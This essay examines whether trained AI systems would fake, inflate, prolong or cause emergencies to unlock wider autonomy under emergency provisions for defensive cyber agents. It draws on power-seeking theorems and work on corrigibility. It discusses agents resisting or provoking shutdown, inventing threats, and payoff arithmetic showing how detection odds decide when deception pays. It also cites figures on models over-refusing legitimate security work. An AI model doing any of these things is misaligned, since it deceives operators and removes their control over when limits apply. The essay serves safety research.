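# Would trained AI systems create or exaggerate emergencies to gain autonomy?

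## How an emergency provision creates an incentive

An emergency provision is a rule that lets an AI system exceed its normal safety limits while a stated emergency lasts. Such rules come up mostly in proposals for defensive AI, which protects computer networks, infrastructure or the public against attack, including attack by other AI systems. They are meant to let the system respond quickly. But if a system can get more done during an emergency, then an emergency helps it achieve whatever objective it has. Crisis manufacturing means causing, exaggerating, prolonging or knowingly failing to prevent an emergency in order to gain or keep wider autonomy. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that come out of real training would do this, and much of the disagreement is about how strongly having a reason to do it implies that they would.

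Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions with tools instead of only answering questions, to defend its network. Normally, the agent is allowed to read logs, raise alerts and install software fixes. It needs a human analyst's approval for anything that could interrupt the business, such as cutting a production server off the network or cancelling every employee's login. While the emergency provision is in effect, the agent may take those steps without asking. The trigger for the provision could be an event such as a ransomware attack, a measurement such as a threat score passing a threshold, or a decision by the head of security. In each case, much of the evidence would come from the agent, since its job is to watch the network.

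### Why anyone would want such a rule

Cyberattackers have become faster than human defenders. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for an autonomous defence system by Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, cites figures showing that an intruder now takes 29 minutes on average to get from the first machine to a second, and that the fastest observed took 27 seconds. According to the paper, software already detects suspicious activity and runs scripted responses, but human analysts still decide which alerts are real and what to do about them. An analyst cannot read an alert, decide that it is real and approve a response within 27 seconds.

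Ordinary safety limits can also get in the way of defence. Models that have learned to refuse dangerous requests also refuse a lot of legitimate security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports refusal rates of 43.8% for hardening a system against attack and 34.3% for analysing malware, and suggests that telling the model it has authorisation may make refusal more likely. A human can rephrase a refused request, but an agent working alone may just fail and leave the machine exposed. Legal limits can hamper defence too, because a defensive AI has to obey the law and an attacking one does not, as the essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out. The essay discusses looser rules for defenders, but notes that these could pose threats of their own.

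*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) includes a rule of this kind in a framework for autonomous cyber defence. It adapts an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, a list of the conditions under which the car may drive itself. The agent's list specifies which assets it may touch, at what times, how sensitive the data may be and which actions it may take. The list can exclude isolating a production machine, but a strong sign of ransomware, together with recent proof that the systems involved are in a trusted state, may temporarily allow it. Alarms can also move the agent between four states: an advisory state, in which it proposes actions and a human approves them; reversible automatic action; high-impact automatic action, which humans authorise in advance and review afterwards; and a halt.

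*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes deciding how much autonomy an action deserves based on its consequences, reversibility, urgency, ease of verification and exposure to adversaries. An emergency makes an action more urgent, but it doesn't make the action easier to undo or verify.

This design is still mostly hypothetical. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reports that in every publicly disclosed case it found of governments using defensive AI, an analyst keeps authority over each action. Research systems show a similar pattern. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), all but a small minority of defensive agents require human approval, while offensive agents largely run without it.

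### A precedent: break-glass access in hospitals

Hospital computer systems have had an emergency provision for about two decades. Access rules normally limit which patient records a clinician can open. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes "break-glass" access, named after the pane over a fire alarm, which lets the clinician override those rules in a true emergency. The clinician must give a justification, and the override is logged automatically and reviewed afterwards. US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*) require organisations that hold electronic health data to have an emergency access procedure and to keep records of activity that someone can examine.

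The rules for overriding patient consent can be strict. In New York State, according to HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the patient must need immediate attention, and asking for consent must threaten a delay that raises the risk to life or health. Only a licensed practitioner, an emergency medical technician, or someone under a practitioner's immediate direction may use the override. The organisation must tell the patient within ten days, and every use is audited.

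Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. They found the uses "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and so many of the stated reasons were stock phrases. A Norwegian study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* found similarly heavy use. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of users had done so.

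At least some of the overuse came from ordinary rules that fitted the work badly. Where staff gave informative reasons, Rostad and Edsberg could use them to work out what those rules ought to have allowed. The overuse isn't evidence that doctors invented emergencies, but staff did use the override well beyond emergencies, and the person who wanted the record was also the person who declared the emergency. A defensive AI would often be in the same position, without the risk of losing a medical licence.

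Time pressure has also led to lighter approval requirements for machines. When the Pentagon updated its rules on autonomous weapons in January 2023, it exempted from senior-level review certain human-supervised systems that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

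### Four behaviours

Crisis manufacturing covers four behaviours, and they differ a good deal in what they ask of the system.

The easiest way for an agent to gain emergency powers is to exaggerate a threat. The agent sees someone scanning the network from outside, which is routine, and reports it as the opening stage of an intrusion. This changes only the analyst's belief or the threat score, not the network itself. In the extreme case, the agent invents the threat. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a test scenario in which an agent with few privileges makes up an emergency to persuade a more privileged agent to widen its access. An honest mistake can look much the same from outside. Kang and colleagues work through an example in which an agent notices a mass renaming of files on a critical server, takes it for ransomware and cuts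 the server off, when the real cause was an approved data migration. A false alarm like that could give an agent emergency powers it wasn't seeking.

An agent can let a threat grow without making a false statement. For example, it could notice a stolen password early, when a routine alert would deal with it, but hold back the alert until the intruder has got far enough to trigger the emergency provision. An outside reviewer would have trouble telling this from ordinary caution. Boboila and colleagues observe that early action rests on weak evidence, and that its benefit is invisible when it succeeds because the attack never happens.

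Prolonging an emergency means keeping it in force after the threat has passed, but it is often unclear whether the threat has passed. A stolen credential can still work after every visible trace of the theft is gone, so a defender who lifts restrictions early may let the attacker back in. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses the same problem on a larger scale. It proposes graduated measures against an AI system that has escaped human control, starting with closer monitoring, isolation and countermeasure AI, and would relax containment only after responders have eliminated the threat. That is sensible, since relaxing containment too soon would undo the progress made. But it also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to end the emergency, and the defensive AI may hold most of the evidence they need.

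An agent could also cause an emergency by disabling a safeguard, leaving a way in for an intruder or setting off a malfunction. People probably picture this version first. It takes the most planning, does real damage and is likely to leave traces in the logs.

### Incentive and propensity

A shopkeeper who has insured the stock for twice its value has an incentive to burn down the shop, but few shopkeepers do it. An incentive exists when some action would better serve a given objective, whether or not anyone takes it. A propensity is how often a system takes an action when it could do otherwise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction for loss of control in general, which it says requires both the relevant capabilities and a "propensity to use" them against human intentions.

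So we can prove that an emergency provision creates an incentive to manufacture crises without knowing how often AI systems would do it. Some people would argue from the incentive to the behaviour using instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, including freedom of action. A system could also raise false alarms out of habit, even where they gain it nothing, because training happened to favour alarm.

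An incentive depends on an objective, and a trained system's objective needs care to identify. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when a high score, called reward, follows it. Training proceeds in episodes, which are stretches of behaviour whose total reward the training process uses to update the system. For the cyber agent, an episode might be one simulated attack from first alarm to clean-up, with points for stopping the intruder and deductions for knocking out services. Designers choose the reward but do not write an objective into the finished system, which may end up aiming at the reward, the assigned task, something else that coincided with high scores, or nothing very coherent.

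A system's horizon is how far ahead consequences can be and still affect its choices. It is easy to confuse with the length of an episode. A system trained on one-hour episodes might have a horizon of one hour, but it might also look only one step ahead, or years ahead if it picked up a longer-term goal during training.

### The causal test

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test for whether a situation can give an agent an incentive to control something. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which one node represents the agent's decision, others its utility (the quantity it maximises), and the rest other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable X only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to X and from X to its utility, meaning that the agent can affect X and X can affect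 its utility.

Their example is a system that picks posts for a user and gets its utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have a reason to manipulate those opinions. For example, a more emotional user may click more predictably. The researchers then change the objective so that the system gets credit for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences would predict. Changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the system's utility, so it has no reason to manipulate them. The posts may still shift the user's opinions as a side effect.

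The formal definition compares two expected utilities. Let the agent decide optimally, given what it observes, o. Now imagine that X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision keeps its usual effect on everything else. Call the utility in that imagined case U(X_d). The agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

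If an agent could change its expected utility by setting X separately from everything else its decision affects, controlling X is a means of getting utility.

Under an emergency provision, the agent's report or action changes the threat level, which triggers wider permission, and the wider permission lets the agent do better on its objective. The real threat level can differ from the one on the dashboard. A false report changes only the dashboard, while causing a crisis changes the real level and, as a result, the dashboard. If the company ties the trigger to sensors that the agent cannot influence and ignores the agent's reports, the agent can no longer widen its permission by exaggerating. It can still do so by causing a crisis, because accurate sensors will detect a real fire regardless of who started it. If the objective gives no credit for anything that the wider permission makes possible,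 the agent gains nothing from any of the four behaviours.

An arrow in such a diagram means only that one thing may depend on another, so a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but not that it is present (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). The test also ignores direction, which matters here because a defensive agent already has a reason to control the threat level, since its job is to lower it. The emergency provision adds a second path, along which a higher threat level helps the agent. Which incentive is stronger depends on quantities, and *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its results do not help to compare the strength of incentives.

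### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent earns 1 unit of its objective per period in normal mode and 3 in emergency mode. A unit could be an attack stopped or a point of reward. If the agent causes a crisis, it earns nothing in the first period and loses another 4 units. There is a 20% chance that somebody finds out, in which case the agent earns nothing from then on. Otherwise emergency mode lasts to the end of the horizon.

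Over a horizon of H periods, an agent that behaves itself earns H. An agent that causes a crisis earns, on average,

−4 + 0.8 × 3 × (H − 1).

With a horizon of four periods that comes to 3.2 against 4, and the crisis is a bad bargain. With five it comes to 5.6 against 5. The crisis pays at every horizon from five periods up. Changing the assumptions moves the threshold:

| Behaviour | Cost | Chance of detection | Shortest horizon at which it pays |
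|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a crisis | first period + 4 | 20% | 5 periods |
| Causing a crisis | first period + 4 | 60% | 27 periods |
| Causing a crisis | first period + 4 | 70% | never |
| Causing a crisis, where the objective also counts the harm | first period + 40 | 20% | 31 periods |
| Letting a threat grow | first period only | 20% | 2 periods |
| Exaggerating a threat | none | 20% | 1 period |

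The cost of 40 represents an agent's concern about the harm a crisis does. This concern raises the threshold from 5 periods to 31, but over a long enough horizon the gains outweigh any fixed cost. By contrast, once the chance of detection reaches two thirds, the expected 3 units per period fall to 1 or less, and no horizon is long enough to make the crisis worthwhile.

That ceiling holds only because the penalty for detection is so large in this example. If discovery only returned the agent to normal mode, a crisis with a 70% chance of detection would be worthwhile for the agent from ten periods on. The size of the penalty matters as much as the quality of the monitoring, and a company that depends on its defensive AI may be slow to switch it off.

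Exaggeration can benefit the agent immediately, without planning or a second period. If a costless false report unlocks emergency mode at once, the agent earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average in the first period, against 1 for an honest report. Prolonging an emergency with a single false report has the same payoff. If the agent had to renew the false report every period, with a fresh 20% risk each time, the effect of the horizon would reverse. Lying in every period would earn more than honesty over horizons of up to ten periods and less over longer ones, because the risk of being caught accumulates.

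The arithmetic doesn't specify the length of a period. Myopic training, which aims at systems whose choices ignore consequences beyond the current step or episode, would remove the incentive to cause a crisis if the crisis took more than one episode to benefit the system. It surely would take that long if each period lasted a month. But if each lasted a minute, all five would fit inside a single episode, such as one simulated attack, and the incentive could remain.

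## The case that capable systems would act on the incentive

People who expect capable systems to manufacture crises think that a system good at achieving objectives would notice the incentive an emergency provision creates and act on it. They don't assume that the system would enjoy power or resent its limits.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that judges outcomes only by how much they help it play chess. It can't play if it is turned off, so it gives shutdown a very low score and acts to prevent it. It also tries to acquire more energy and matter, because these would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone in the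 process.

Omohundro appeals to a theorem from economics to explain why an AI system might pursue one goal single-mindedly. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles, using up fuel without ever improving its position by its own standards. According to the theorem, an agent that nobody can exploit through flaws like this must behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of some objective. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws wherever doing so takes few enough resources. The limit of this process is the idealized maximizer, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value for one fixed objective.

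Omohundro also doubts that barriers would hold such a system for long. If designers use the operating system to stop it from modifying itself, and doing so would serve its goals, it will look for a way around the barrier. If they give it an aversion to changing its own code, it may build a second program to do the work. Permission limits are also barriers, and designers who include an emergency provision have built a way past them.

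Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoids calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

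Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that an agent may decide resources and knowledge aren't worth the effort of acquiring them, particularly when it competes with others of similar power. The argument for self-preservation also assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. But a modest goal isn't necessarily safe. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as checking used nothing that mattered to it. An agent with the goal of keeping intruders out could likewise always inspect one more server.

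He also warns against relying on good behaviour that depends on the situation. An agent might cooperate with people while cooperation is the best way to reach its goal, and stop as soon as it isn't. If that is right, a clean record in normal mode is weak evidence of how a defensive agent would behave when an emergency would benefit it.

### Agents that plan and understand their situation

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) tries to make the argument without assuming that AI systems are idealized maximizers, since today's systems aren't. It considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, strategy or persuasion. They use a model of the world to plan in pursuit of objectives. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning the model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining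 or losing power over people and the environment. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

A defensive agent would need much of this awareness for its ordinary work. It has to know which permissions exist, who grants them and what they allow. It also has to know about the emergency provision in order to follow it.

Carlsmith then claims that if such a system misbehaves because it is planning in pursuit of a faulty objective, we should expect some of the misbehaviour to be power-seeking, meaning that the system acquires resources, permissions or influence, or resists limits, beyond what its task requires. He reasons that having power means having more options, and the more options an agent has, the more likely it is that one of them leads to an outcome it ranks highly.

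One objection is that most people don't seem very interested in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Similarly, if one report were enough to trigger an emergency provision, an agent that would never bother with a long campaign to escape its limits might still exaggerate that report.

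Carlsmith also considers that training might produce a system that plans well but doesn't consider plans to gain power. For example, an AI system that runs an electrical grid might have a faulty objective that leads it to send electricity only to town A during storms. It could pursue that objective cleverly without considering how to stop engineers from overriding it. Developers will certainly train against any power-seeking they can observe, so this might be the normal case. But Carlsmith suspects that avoiding such plans would be "a delicate dance", since the system would have to know how gaining power could help it achieve its objective and consistently ignore that option.

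He treats convergence as an empirical claim and considers this step one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead. Convergence supports a prediction only if the system is planning towards a faulty objective, power would help it achieve that objective, and the system can recognise this. An emergency provision makes the second condition more likely to hold because it grants extra power in an emergency. Whether the system has a faulty objective and plans towards it depends on its training.

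### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of this argument into a theorem. It models the world as a set of states and actions, with fixed probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total, or long-run average, of those numbers. The theorem concerns which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

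There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any one reward function and shuffle its values among the states. They call the full set of shuffled versions an orbit. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour the first as favour the second.

The theorem applies when the environment has a certain symmetry. Suppose one action leads to a small region of the world and another to a large one. The symmetry holds if the large region contains a copy of the small one, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns every future available in the small region into a future available in the large one. If a reward function favours the small region, swapping the rewards of those same states produces a reward function that favours the large region. Each reward function that favours the small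 region therefore has its own counterpart that favours the large one, so those favouring the small region can't outnumber those favouring the large one.

Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to state A, where it stays for good. The other leads to a hub, from which it can move to B, C or D and stay there. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so only the final state's reward matters. If the four rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. In 18 of these, the 10 goes to B, C or D, so going to the hub is optimal three times in four. The same fraction holds if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, because each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward.

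Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the best score an agent could get from that state onward, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The hub has an advantage only if the agent looks ahead. An agent that cares only about the next state compares A's reward with the hub's own reward, and each is equally likely to be higher. Turner and colleagues also prove a version of the result that holds however heavily the agent discounts the future, but it requires a stricter symmetry that few environments have.

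The far-sighted version applies well to shutdown. A system that has shut down is in a single state it can't leave, while a running system can usually reach many others. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, but other moves keep thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

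The original theorem covers only optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal at anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that restriction. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from the small set of outcomes to the large one. In the hub example, every setting that sends the agent to A has three variants that send it to the hub, made by swapping A with B, C or D. Even an agent that picks a final state at random goes through the hub three times in four. The result fails for an agent that takes the same action whatever its settings. But developers presumably want training methods they can use for many different tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli expect methods to become more retargetable as they improve.

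Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. They count every shuffled version of a reward function equally, while real designers try to choose a good one. The philosophers Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney dispute that arguments of this kind can predict what real systems would do.

### Emergency mode as the hub

Emergency mode resembles the hub because its extra permissions let the cyber agent reach more outcomes. If three out of four possible outcomes required those permissions, and each of the four was equally likely to be the best one for the agent's objective, there would be a three-in-four chance that the agent would do best by getting into emergency mode.

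But emergency mode adds to the agent's normal options without replacing them, so the two sets of outcomes overlap. Turner and colleagues give an example of such an overlap in an appendix. One action leads to a position with three possible final outcomes, and the other leads directly to two of the same three. The first position has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the action that leads there is optimal only one time in three, when the best outcome is the one that only it can reach. Otherwise, the other action reaches the best outcome sooner. Similarly, an agent that can get what it needs in normal mode has no reason to go through an emergency. The incentive therefore depends on how often the best outcome requires the extra permissions, and we can't derive that frequency from the theorem.

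Emergencies are also supposed to end. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward gains nothing from a day of extra permissions that has no lasting effect. It would gain if it could use that day to secure something lasting, such as a second administrator account, or if it could keep the emergency going indefinitely. An agent with a shorter horizon might value the extra permissions even if they lasted only a day.

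The mapping also leaves out the cost and risk of getting there. In the example, reaching the hub is free and certain. A one-off cost wouldn't change the answer, since it disappears in a long-run average, but a risk of permanent shutdown would. Suppose again that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent's attempt to create an emergency succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the company shuts the agent down and it earns nothing more. The attempt is then worth p times the best of three rewards. Since A's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the attempt is worth more than A is

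p × 3/4.

With a 20% risk of detection, the attempt is the better choice for 60% of reward functions instead of 75%. With a risk of one third, it is better for exactly half, and above that, staying in normal mode is better for most. So even if one accepts the argument from counting reward functions, it supports no conclusion about emergency provisions until someone specifies how likely the agent is to be caught and what happens to it then.

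### Goals that fit the training

Training influences which goal an agent ends up with. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the power-seeking result still holds when we account for this. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. They assume that the agent learns a goal from this set, though not necessarily the one its designers intended.

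One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. A cyber agent's training might similarly leave open whether its goal is to stop intruders, to lower the threat score or to get incidents closed.

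The proof depends on states that the agent never visited in training. The rewards of these states didn't affect its training, so we can shuffle them and every resulting goal is still consistent with that training. Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or continue. Shutting down earns the shutdown state's reward once, while continuing lets the agent reach other states that it can visit repeatedly.

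Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shutdown state has a reward of 5, and that another state has a reward of 1 and is worth three visits after discounting. Shutting down earns 5 and carrying on earns 3, so the agent shuts down. With the rewards swapped, shutting down earns 1 and carrying on earns 15, so the agent carries on. A swap like this always turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that opposes it, provided the agent values the future enough for the other state to be worth more than one visit. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that oppose it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, that is three quarters, as in the hub example.

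Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects that goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives a lot of weight to the future.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training.

The last assumption fits an emergency provision badly, because after most emergencies the network returns to normal and the agent is back in states it encountered in training. The random choice of goal is also doubtful. If training favours some compatible goals over others, for example because they are simpler, the true share could be well above or below n/(n + 1). Krakovna and Kramar also analyse an agent that avoids shutdown, which is quite different from one that seeks extra permissions.

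Their argument does show why good behaviour in training may not settle whether a system would act on the incentive. If the cyber agent trained only in normal mode, its training would be consistent both with goals that make emergency permissions worthless and with goals that make them very valuable. Developers could rule out some of these goals by including emergencies in training and penalising false alarms, but only to the extent that they could tell which alarms were false.

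### The button problem

The off switch is the best-studied switch in this literature. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent scores its second action by an ordinary work objective unless the button was pressed, in which case it uses a different objective that gives a fixed score for shutting down. The programmers want the agent neither to prevent the press nor to cause it.

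The difficulty is choosing the payoff. Say that the work is worth 10 and that there is a 50% chance of a press. By manipulating the programmers, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the distraction reduces the value of its work to 9. With these invented numbers, the agent expects to score:

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
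|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by preventing the button press when the payoff for it is too low, and by causing it when the payoff is too high. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the agent can take a manipulative action, even one with some downside for the agent, and the payoff is far enough off in either direction. They point out that an agent unable to reach the button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers would press it. This is close to manufacturing a crisis, since the harm is meant to alarm people into pressing the button. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, considers the same danger in systems designed to seek their own shutdown, and argues that it is not so serious.

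A payoff of exactly 10 removes both incentives in the table, but only while the work is worth 10. If the agent has a stroke of luck and its work becomes more valuable, it gains by preventing the press. If things go badly, it gains by causing one. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an AI system indifferent to a similar device, a detonator that humans could use to destroy it. Soares and colleagues examine a version of this idea that recalculates the payoff for each first action a. To the shutdown objective they add the correction

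f(a) = E[work objective | no press, a] − E[shutdown objective | press, a].

The first term adds the score the agent would have expected from its work without a press, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent then expects the same score whether or not there is a press, so it will not accept even a small loss in its work to make a press more or less likely.

The agent can still gain by controlling *when* the button is pressed. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The correction therefore pays 10 after a press as well, and the agent gets 10 either way. An emergency provision with this kind of compensation could have the same flaw. An agent would have a reason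 to trigger an emergency whenever its defence was going badly, and collect the score it would have expected if the defence had been going well.

The corrected agent also has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. It wouldn't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make sure that new software it writes obeys the shutdown command. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still open.

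### Changing permissions instead of goals

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a switch that moves an AI system from optimising one objective to optimising another, and the switch in the button problem is of this type. An emergency provision keeps the agent's objective the same and changes which actions it may take, so the direction of the incentive is much easier to predict.

With a switch that changes goals, the agent may gain from causing the press or from preventing it, depending on how the designers scaled the two payoffs. With a switch that only adds permissions, the agent can do everything it could do before, and more. If N is the set of plans available in normal mode and E is the larger set available in emergency mode, then

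max over E of U ≥ max over N of U,

where U is the expected value of a plan under the agent's one objective. Apart from what it costs to get there, emergency mode can't make an idealized maximizer worse off. So the switch itself gives the agent a reason to cause the press and never a reason to prevent it. For a defensive agent, the harm done by a real attack pulls the other way, but a false report does no such harm.

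The designers also have no shutdown payoff to adjust. They could deduct points from the agent's score whenever emergency mode is on, but they would have to estimate what the extra permissions are worth to it. Too small a deduction would leave the agent with an incentive to cause emergencies, and too large a deduction would give it a reason not to report a real attack.

People also use the two switches for different reasons. Programmers press a shutdown button when the AI system itself is behaving badly, so an agent that does harm to get the button pressed has to appear responsible for it. A security team declares an emergency when someone other than the agent seems to be attacking. An agent that wants the extra permissions needs the team to blame an outsider, because an agent that gets blamed is more likely to lose permissions than gain them. Successfully manufacturing a crisis therefore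 usually involves deception, which puts an honest agent at a disadvantage but gives investigators something specific to look for.

When an emergency ends, the agent goes from the larger set of plans back to the smaller one. This can't benefit an idealized maximizer and may leave it worse off. The agent is then much like one that gets too low a payoff when its shutdown button is pressed, except that it loses only some of its options. It has a reason to keep the emergency from ending, for example by reporting that the intruder may still be inside.

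## The case that the usefulness of power does not predict its pursuit

An idealized maximizer would prolong an emergency whenever doing so scored higher on its one objective, because nothing else matters to it. Most agents we know of care about several things. Some philosophers argue that, for this reason, the usefulness of an action to an agent does not predict whether the agent will take it.

### From useful to pursued

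Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

When Bostrom states the instrumental convergence thesis, he treats the usefulness of something as if it implied that agents would pursue it. Thorstad objects that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even if something would serve one of an agent's goals, whether the agent pursues it depends on everything the agent cares about.

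Carlsmith explained that most people lack interest in power because it is hard to get. That doesn't explain why Thorstad wouldn't rob the bank in his example, since he stipulates that he would get away with it and holds back because of a competing value.

How far agents would go to gain power also matters. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. So Thorstad thinks an argument for catastrophe has to show more than that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people wouldn't want them to have. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

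A slight misalignment could be enough to make an agent manufacture a crisis. It might care a little too much about stopping intruders and a little too little about accurate reports. Reporting a routine scan as the start of an intrusion is closer to padding an expenses claim than to robbing a bank, and plenty of people with decent values pad their expenses. Thorstad admits that he may bend his scruples from time to time. The clinicians in the hospital Rostad and Edsberg studied presumably cared about their patients' privacy but still routinely used the emergency override. Letting an intruder in to cause a crisis is closer to robbing a bank, though, because it would seriously damage things a decent agent cares about.

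Adding a competing value to the earlier arithmetic shows how strong that value would have to be to prevent lying. A false report with no penalty raised the cyber agent's expected earnings from 1 unit per period to 2.4. Suppose the agent also counts making a false report as a one-time loss of 5 units. Lying gains it 1.4 units per period, so honesty is the better choice over three periods, when lying would gain 4.2 units, but not over four, when it would gain 5.6. An agent that treated honesty as a rule, instead of weighing it against earnings, would report truthfully over any horizon.

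### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad also argues that the theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't prove enough to support the case for catastrophe. Avoiding shutdown would help an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it isn't a reason to start trying. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also use "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could want power in order to save the whales.

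With an emergency provision, we don't need that conjecture, because the rule itself grants wider permissions in an emergency. Exaggerating a threat would be harmful even if the agent only wanted to protect the network better, because the company would lose control over when the normal limits apply.

Thorstad then describes a case in which counting reward functions gives a strange result. The single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. Anyone who accepts this could make AI systems safe just by offering them Dreamland. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the view that a sophisticated agent would value all these similar states about equally. But then the number of states in a region doesn't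 predict whether the agent will go there, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

The same problem affects the comparison between emergency mode and the hub. A designer could add a thousand trivial options to normal mode, such as a choice of fonts for the daily report, and nobody would expect this to make false alarms less likely. The agent's incentive to raise a false alarm depends on whether the extra permissions help with its actual objective.

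Thorstad's most basic objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, at −150 and −500, three quarters of the ways to shuffle the four numbers give a crime the highest value, as in the hub example, but that is no evidence of how dangerous Thorstad is.

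Krakovna and Kramar's version of the argument partly answers this objection, because it shuffles only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training. But it still assumes that those rewards are assigned at random, whereas a person who has learned not to rob people on one street applies the same lesson on other streets. Thorstad expects AI systems to extend their goals more sensibly as they become more capable and train in more varied environments. Whether they do is an empirical question, and there is now some evidence on it.

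### Agents with random desires

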